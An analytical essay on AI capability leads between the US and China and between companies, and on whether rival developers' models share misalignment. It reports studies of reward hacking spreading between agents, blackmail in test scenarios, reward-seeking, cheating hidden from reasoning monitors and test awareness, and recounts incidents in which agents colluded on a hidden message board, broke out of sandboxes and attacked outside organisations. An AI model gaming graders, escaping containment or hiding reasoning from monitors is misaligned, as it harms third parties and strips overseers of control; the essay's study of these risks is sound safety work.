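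The gap with China is wider. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch's index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could pause for a month without losing their lead to China. He cites a study by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, as evidence that Chinese models are more than one to three months behind. According to a reply to him, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on October 23, 2026, scores 162 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score six months earlier.

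The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a slightly larger gap in spring 2026. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and concluded that China was falling further behind. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. In July, Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), disputes that claim, citing a joint assessment by the US and UK governments.

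Informal estimates from the autumn are similar. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were closer to the frontier in early 2026. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch's index to compare them with closed models released since January. The open models lagged by four months on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025.

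| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model and the frontier (Epoch AI) | November 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Chinese and American models, average (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | spring 2026 | 8 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier (Epoch's index) | October 2026 | 6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, average (Edwards and Emberson) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |

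All these figures are rough, partly because new models arrive only every few weeks or months. Suppose a follower's model scores 145, and the leaders scored 143 in March and 147 in June. Counting the follower's lag from March overstates it, and counting from June understates it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

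Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports. The two evidently measure different things, and neither converts easily into months, because the last few per cent on a test may take much longer to gain than the first fifty.

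### What the public scores leave out

Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, and they never release some of them at all. If the leader keeps a model in-house for *x* months and its rival does so for *y* months, then

true lead = measured gap + *x* − *y*.

If two developers' releases are six months apart, but the leader waits three months before releasing a model and the rival waits two weeks, the leader's true lead is eight and a half months. If the rival waits longer than the leader, the true lead is shorter than the gap between releases. Anthropic's pause on general releases will make the company seem to fall behind even if its research has not slowed. The true lead is the relevant one for containment, because an internal model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has seen it.

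An overall score can also hide large differences between abilities. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the top American models in mathematics but not in other areas. In June another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which the AI carries out programming tasks by itself. A system that programs very well may be able to break out of a sandbox or speed up AI research even if its average score is unremarkable. Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that people talk about leading in AI without saying in which capabilities or for how long.

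The abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to compare, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which is based on tests of public models at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The uncertainty about internal models is even greater.

### Copying, theft and departing staff

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and would continue. The rest comes from the US, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models.

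The AI Futures Project's estimates, given earlier, imply that access to new American work saves China four to eight months of the year it would otherwise need to catch up. This second part would then account for between a third and two thirds of the catching up.

Of these sources, tilmanr and Schaeffer pay most attention to distillation, because it plausibly contributes a lot and companies can do something about it. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic suggests that the US might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of export controls. That would double or triple the present lead. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, and nobody has yet shown that they could extend the lead that much without stopping nearly all distillation and evasion.

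Stolen weights shorten a lead most abruptly, but the thief still has to train the next system, so the lead can grow again if the company improves its security. Leaked training methods help a rival less at first, but the help may last longer, since the rival can use them in every later model. These leaks are also harder to stop, because researchers who leave a company take what they know with them. This may be one reason American developers stay so close to each other.

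Wang writes that high pay and plentiful computing power also draw many Chinese researchers to American companies. But The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent into the US has fallen sharply, so this US advantage may be shrinking.

### Chips and faster research

Computing power is the most obvious way to lengthen a lead. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese developers are short of it because of export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in a single year.

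Export controls have not fully kept advanced American chips from Chinese companies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling. Chinese companies have also been able to rent time on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

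The rule could matter a great deal to Moonshot. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and fall about six months further behind for every year this lasted. If each release improved enough to make up for the longer wait, its newest model would only be about three months older on average. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

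AI systems that help with AI research can lengthen a lead too, because the company with the best system gets the most help. But a follower soon has an equally good system, and one that copies the leader's model gets the same help almost immediately. The advantage lasts only if the leader can run more copies of its system and more experiments than the follower, which again takes computing power.

### Spending a lead and rebuilding it

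According to Bauschard, Amodei holds that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because slowing down any more could let those projects pull ahead. This treats a lead as something a country can use only once. Parrack (2026) disagrees. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought in October, he argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which the US can use to rebuild a lead of a few months.

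Other estimates of the ratio are lower. Wang puts it at about seven, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of just over six.

Adding computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their systems are equally capable. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power.

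Suppose an American company uses its whole lead on safety, and a Chinese rival catches up. If the American company then resumes at full speed, it makes 1.9 months of its rival's progress every month and regains a six-month lead in a little under seven months. It could instead give research only twice as much computing power as its rival does, which would leave over 40% of its computing power for safety and security and still gain it about five months a year. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might lose no time if it prevented accidents that force a company to stop.

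The record since 2023 gives little support to these speeds. A company 1.9 times as fast as its rivals would have built a lead of years by now, but the American lead has stayed at around seven months. Copying could explain much of the difference, and computing power may matter more now that AI systems do a growing share of the research. Parrack's argument therefore depends on better security. He says this himself, calling the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy most of it overnight, and he favors pacing partly because it would give companies time to protect their models.

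He considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. AI Futures Project has estimated that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its 12%, the combined project would have nearly as much as Google and more than OpenAI. CSIS likewise argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough computing power for one developer to match the best American ones. CSIS thinks China already has enough chips for the largest recent training runs, though by 2030 a single model may take millions.

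Parrack replies that if China put half of its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). He thinks each leading US company could match the Chinese effort with a small fraction of its own resources. On the older figures above, though, half of China's computing power would be 6% of the world's, equal to two fifths of Google's share and possibly all of OpenAI's. Pooling is therefore a serious problem for the claim about research speed, but less so for the claim that the US could deploy far more AI.

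The second objection is that export controls might fail during a US slowdown, giving China more computing power just as American companies were using less of theirs for research. Parrack's version of pacing partly guards against this because it limits how much computing power companies use for research but lets them keep deploying AI. They could keep building data centres and switch them to research if China began to catch up. This protection would be weaker under a broader slowdown that cut investment in chips.

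Finally, the US might lose its lead by accident and never recover it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying it could become "impossible for you to ever catch up", because better AI helps build better AI. By Parrack's figures, a leading Chinese company would pull further ahead only if its better systems made its research more than 1.9 times as productive as its American rival's. That seems unlikely today with a lead of a month or two, but it is easier to imagine once AI does nearly all the research. Parrack also argues that even at parity the US could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. This would be reassuring only if the defenders were trustworthy.

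The argument is much weaker for a single company than for the US as a whole. A company that uses up its lead over China may be able to rebuild it, but by then another American company with as much computing power may be ahead. Based on the AI Futures Project's figures for each company's share of computing power, Google might regain a lost lead over OpenAI, but OpenAI could not count on regaining one over Google.

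### OpenAI's lost weeks

OpenAI provides the closest thing to a real test. After its two-week pause in August, it paused training again in September following more incidents with its AI agents, and at the end of that month it cancelled the release of a new model. Parrack estimates that the forced pauses, the cancelled release and some failed training runs have together set the company back by weeks to months. The pauses alone must account for only part of that delay.

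Meanwhile, competitors kept releasing models. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. In November, after OpenAI had released its GPT-6.2 models, one of OpenAI's models ranked second. OpenAI had therefore lost time but stayed in the leading group.

This is mildly encouraging for companies that fear any pause would ruin them, but it is weak evidence. The leader on such an index changes often, so Google might have taken first place anyway. OpenAI may have had unreleased models in reserve, and a company that scraps a release can still use the model internally and learn from it. All the interruptions happened at one large, rich company within about two months, so they are more like one case than several. A smaller developer might have lost customers or staff that it could not win back, and even OpenAI might not have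 recovered so quickly from a six-month pause.

### The nearest rival and the nearest careless one

In the earlier formula, the time gained from the leader's containment is the smaller of *B* and *L* + *R*, where *B* is how long the leader's own restrictions hold, *L* is its lead and *R* is how long the rival's restrictions hold. The table sets *B* at 12 months and covers one rival at a time. The leads are in line with the measured gaps, except the lead over the thief, which is assumed. All the values of *R* are also assumed.

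| Who obtains a system as capable as the leader's | *L* | *R* | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful American company | 2 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| A careless American company | 2 months | 2 weeks | 2.5 months |
| A careless Chinese company | 6 months | 2 weeks | 6.5 months |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | 4 months | none | 4 months |
| Someone who steals the leader's weights | 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.5 months |

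The nearest rival is probably American, but it may not be the one that ends the delay. If it contains its system for a year, it does not shorten the delay, and a less careful developer further behind ends it instead. If the only rivals were the American company two months behind the leader and the careless Chinese company in the table, the American company would end the delay only if its restrictions held for less than four and a half months.

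Developers cannot contain open-weight models after release. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 11 days after launching the model, and from then on anyone with enough computing power could run it without restrictions. A Chinese developer that was careful with its own copies would still end the delay if it published the weights of a dangerous model. Edwards and Emberson's four-month figure is an average from early 2026, and the more recent comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the delay might now be closer to six months.

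If the leader's system is dangerous before its release, the time the leader keeps it in-house adds to these leads. Three months of secrecy would extend the delay in the Chinese case from six and a half months to nine and a half, provided nobody stole or leaked the work. Secrecy adds much less against an American rival that keeps its own best models in-house for as long.

These measurements don't show which developers are careless, and a company's nationality is a poor guide to that. Which developers are careless affects what the leader should do, because export controls and defences against distillation can hold back a careless developer in China but not one in California that is two months behind and has its own chips.

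## Whether competitors' systems would be misaligned in the same way

A careless developer ends the delay only if its system is dangerous. The earlier calculations assumed the same hazard for every uncontained system, but one company's training might produce a misaligned system when another's does not. The value of the leader's containment therefore depends partly on whether frontier developers make the same mistakes.

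### What shared faults would change

Suppose each of four developers has a 20% chance of building a dangerously misaligned system. If their faults are independent, the chance that all four systems are safe is 0.8^4, or 41%, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is 59%. If the faults are fully shared, the systems are either all dangerous or all safe, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is 20%.

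Shared faults make the world safer in this example, but they also make the leader's containment less useful. Containment can prevent harm only if the leader's system is dangerous, and if faults are fully shared, the three rivals' systems are then dangerous too. If faults are independent, there is a 51% chance (0.8^3) that all three rivals' systems are safe, in which case the leader has contained the only dangerous system.

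The table below uses the first section's hazards but applies them only to systems that turn out to be dangerous. The hazards are 5% a month for an uncontained system and 1% a month for a contained one, with three rivals arriving at month 3.

| | Chance of catastrophe over a year, independent faults | Chance of catastrophe over a year, fully shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contains | 27% | 17% |
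| Only the leader contains | 22% | 15% |
| All four contain | 7% | 6% |

The leader's containment lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points if faults are independent, but by less than two if they are shared.

On the other hand, shared faults make evidence about one system informative about the rest. Let *p* be the chance that any one system is dangerous, and *w* the probability that faults are fully shared rather than independent. If the leader discovers that its own system is dangerous, the chance that a given rival's system is dangerous rises from *p* to

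*w* + (1 − *w*)*p*.

With *p* at 20% and *w* at one half, this is 60%. A rival that hears of the discovery then has a much stronger reason to contain its own system, and a fix that works on the leader's system is more likely to work on the rival's.

### Similar faults at very different rates

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers, in simulated scenarios where an AI agent met obstacles to its goals. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

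More recent work suggests that blackmail is less universal. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but not reinforcement learning. They list three traits that this version has and other models lack, including blackmail in what they call a "highly contrived" scenario from the 2025 study.

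*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on cheating among AI agents that can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat.

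The effect appeared in all five OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models from Meta and Alibaba. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the only other commercial model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's models share this fault, but much weaker evidence that other frontier developers' models have it.

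Even Claude Opus 5.5 cheats in other settings. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation for the model reports this, as does OpenAI's for GPT-5.6.

An experiment at Meta ranked the companies in nearly the opposite order. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, which learned to cheat in different ways. They then gave other models ten examples of the cheating model's code to consult while writing their own. The table shows how often some of these models cheated.

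| Model | After seeing the Qwen model's code | After seeing the Gemma model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.4% | 0.0% |

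When shown the same code, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never cheated, while Anthropic's three models cheated between 4% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat far more often than the other. A low rate may also mean that a model could not work out how to use the cheat, rather than that it did not tend to use it, although this is harder to believe of a model as capable as GPT-5.5.

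*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares developers more directly. It reports how often AI agents sent misaligned emails, such as those containing false claims, manipulation or proposals to collude. The average was 15% for five Anthropic models, 12% for four from Google and 11% for three from OpenAI, but individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. The standard deviation among models from the same developer was about 10 percentage points. Given that variation, chance alone would typically make the averages of groups this small differ by around five points. The actual standard deviation between developers was about two points, so these results provide no evidence that the rate depended on which company trained the model.

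Current models therefore seem to share many kinds of fault, but to differ enormously in how often they show them. Differences this large could decide whether a system is dangerous. A leading developer that finds a serious fault in its own system has reason to suspect its rivals' systems, but cannot assume that they are as bad. It also cannot assume that its own next model will resemble its last.

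### Why similar training might produce similar faults

All these companies use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever habits go with high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simulations, traits become more common during training if they correlate positively with reward and rarer if they correlate negatively.

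A simplified example shows how two companies' models could end up with the same fault. Suppose one model tries to exploit its grader (the automated process that scores its work) in 10% of its attempts and the other does so in 1%. For both, exploits succeed 60% of the time and honest attempts 40%. If each round of training reproduced attempts in proportion to their success, the odds of an exploit would grow by half each round. After 20 rounds, the first model would try to exploit its grader almost every time, and the second would do so 97% of the time. But after ten rounds the rates would be 87% and 37%, so models under the same training pressure can still differ widely for a while.

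Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs of this pressure in OpenAI's o3. They tested for reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even if its users or developer want something else. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set this was reversed. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

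For a version of o3 from late in a training run without safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, while the other copy broke it 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking in other companies' models. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. These are observations rather than measurements by the same method, so they show that more than one company's models have the fault, but not that it is equally strong in each.

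*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If two developers measured similar pressures in their own training, they would have good reason to expect similar faults before either had found any.

One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. A trick that works on one task helps only with that task, whereas paying attention to the grader could help with all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare. The model assumes that reward-seeking raises scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, which nobody has established for real systems. If the model is right, competitors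 that all broaden their training are moving towards the same kind of misalignment.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, though. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that results from one company's training run hold generally.

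Similar training data could be another shared cause of misalignment, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Hu and colleagues at Meta gave four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families documents about how program-testing software works, then trained them on programming tasks with a grader they could fool. All four learned to cheat, but their written reasoning hid or disguised the cheating in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Gemma and Llama. A company that copied a rival's monitoring could therefore miss the same fault in its own system.

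Cheating on programming tests is far from catastrophic, but a model that learns to do it may also misbehave in other settings. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) reports wider misalignment in an Olmo model that had learned to cheat during training.

Distillation can pass on faults as well as abilities. Engels and Nanda traced much of the Gemini version's blackmail to the "teacher", the model whose answers served as training examples. Leaving some small sets of prompts out of the training did not remove the behaviour, but having a different teacher answer them did. A company that distils a rival's model might therefore inherit faults that its filters miss.

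But Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found that one trait, censorship, did not transfer. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on comparable ones, yet American models trained on its answers were no more censored than before. All three researchers work at CTGT, which makes such models. They trained the models on financial reasoning, which may have given the censorship little chance to spread.

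Agents can also pick up faults from each other while they work, as both cheating experiments show, though the effect may not last. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Containment that keeps a company's agents away from other developers' agents would reduce this spread but would not remove faults that came from training.

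Developers also train their models differently, which could lead to different faults. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that Anthropic has its model generate some of the data that shapes its character, while OpenAI tries to teach its models a written specification.

Systems misaligned in the same way might not work together. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its own current actions, so a rival's uncontained reward-seeker would have no particular reason to help the leader's system escape.

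### A test that would settle it

Comparisons between models become unreliable when the models suspect a test. Suppose two models would both cheat 40% of the time when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the first suspects a test in 90% of cases and the second in 10%, their measured cheating rates will be 4% and 36%, although they have the same fault. A perfect record like that of Claude Opus 5.5 could come from better training or from better recognition of tests.

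With more training, models seem to suspect more often that they are being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of Olmo that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version said it suspected a test roughly twice as often. The same post cites work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that such suspicion makes models look safer than they are.

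The best available test would be to repeat the promise experiment on every frontier developer's models, with equivalent documents and the same tasks, at several points in training. The method changes a model's beliefs through training rather than in the prompt, so the model has less reason to suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and correctly identified which was which. If reward-seeking grew during training at every company, as it did in o3, that would be strong evidence of a common cause. If it grew at only some companies, researchers could compare the companies' training methods to find out why.

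Reward-seeking is only one fault, so evaluators would also have to test whether other faults found in one company's systems occur in the other companies' systems. Suppose a typical fault occurs in 20% of systems, but in 60% of rivals' systems when the leader's has it. The earlier formula then gives *w* = 0.5. Tests on today's models could give only a rough estimate, because more capable systems may have different faults.

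To compare misalignment across companies, evaluators would need to retrain unreleased versions of each company's models, and competitors are unlikely to give each other that access. Embedded evaluators could make the comparison if several companies admitted them on the same terms. Apollo Research has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI, but the comparison would need the same access at OpenAI's competitors.

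## Whether evidence of misalignment at one developer changes what others do

A developer that catches its own system misbehaving can warn its competitors, and this may be the most valuable result of containment. In the earlier example with hazards, the leader's containment lowers the chance of catastrophe over a year from 86% to 77%. If evidence from the contained system also persuaded all three rivals to contain theirs from the day they caught up, the chance would fall to 32%. Even a one-in-three chance of persuading them would lower the risk by about another 15 percentage points on average, compared with nine from the leader's containment alone.

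For evidence of misalignment at one developer to change what its competitors do, someone has to detect the behaviour and recognise it as misalignment, the developer has to disclose it, and competitors have to believe the report and act on it. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Because OpenAI's containment failed, the case shows how competitors react to an escape, and only indirectly how they would react to an attempt that a company stopped.

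### Ten weeks from the first message to disclosure

The agents responsible ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training were leaving each other unauthorised messages by May 12 and had reached the internet without permission by May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant it was. They fixed the faults they had found and cybersecurity tests resumed, but by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

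Many of these agents were stuck on a hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly studying the period from July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

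Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would reject it. They most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and refused to take part.

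Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by itself and, as Nolan reports, had told law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message | 0 |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 60 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | 65 |
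| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert | 68 |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 70 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 106 |

Ten weeks is long compared with the leads measured earlier. A rival two months behind OpenAI would have had an equally capable system before hearing the warning. Much of the delay was avoidable, because OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

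### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have found the incidents either.

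The first three incidents the company found were milder than OpenAI's. In each, a single model worked alone on its assigned exercise, in a test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January incident was the earliest, about six months before OpenAI's disclosure. A warning from OpenAI would have come too late to prevent it even if OpenAI had reported the first messages in May.

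Anthropic was slower to recognise what it had found. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told the models they had no internet access and the models said they believed the systems they attacked were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this judgement in a later assessment, and now thinks the models were reckless and explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack, with stronger hints that the targets were real, it usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concedes that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

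A monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The July report gave competitors reason to check their sandboxes, and the revised judgement in the later report gave them reason to check their models too. In the previous section's example, learning that the leader's system is dangerous raises a rival's estimate of the chance that its own system is dangerous from 20% to 60%. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the incident came only from a badly configured sandbox, and so is no evidence about its own model, its estimate rises only to 40%.

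### Whether anyone outside can check

Competitors and governments also have to believe the report. Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic about the incidents in August. After it replied, he wrote back that nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that its usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents, because it was withholding the logs. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of the logs, since it was protecting the organisations its models had attacked, but outsiders still have to rely on its word.

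Outside investigators can see such records without publishing them. METR's work at OpenAI showed the value of this. People had assumed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, but roughly 700 did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). However, the investigation's terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's own response. Critics objected that the investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, but it depended on OpenAI for access.

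Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. METR can examine records from outside the periods of the four incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

A company can also make its report more credible by accepting a setback because of what it found. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that OpenAI's training pause counts against the theory that the incident was marketing, since a company would be unlikely to invent an incident that forced it to stop training. The same post warns that victims also have interests. Hugging Face promotes openly available models, and its account emphasised how useful a Chinese open-weight model had been in analysing the attack.

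### What the incident caused and what was already under way

Some of Anthropic's later actions can be traced to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests while it secured them, and it stopped some of the riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) described it as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. Anthropic attributes these steps partly to its own incidents, but it found most of those because of OpenAI's.

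Anthropic also used the details OpenAI had published to build simulations of the incident and test its own models in them. The model it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. None of the publicly available models it tested behaved as badly. Building tests from another company's failure is probably the most direct use of such evidence, and it requires more detail than a press release usually gives.

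Anthropic's other safety work predated the incident. In February it had undone three days of training on another model after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool its grader. In the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic was therefore already worried when the incident happened, so its response is weak evidence about how a careless developer would respond.

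The staff petition is harder to attribute to the incident OpenAI disclosed. It appeared a week after the disclosure, and Nolan suggests that the incident alarmed people inside the companies. But the petition is about the automation of AI research and does not mention the incident. Axios reports that Anthropic had called on June 4, nearly seven weeks before the disclosure, for a globally coordinated way to pause. When Anthropic endorsed the petition, it cited its own research from the previous month.

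The incident may still have attracted signatures or made the companies more willing to endorse the text. It also changed some minds. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, writes that before the break-in he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down, but that OpenAI in particular might now need to stop and fix severe misalignment. He also notes that SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing from the signatories. If concern spreads mainly among companies that already have many concerned employees, it does less to reduce the danger from the others.

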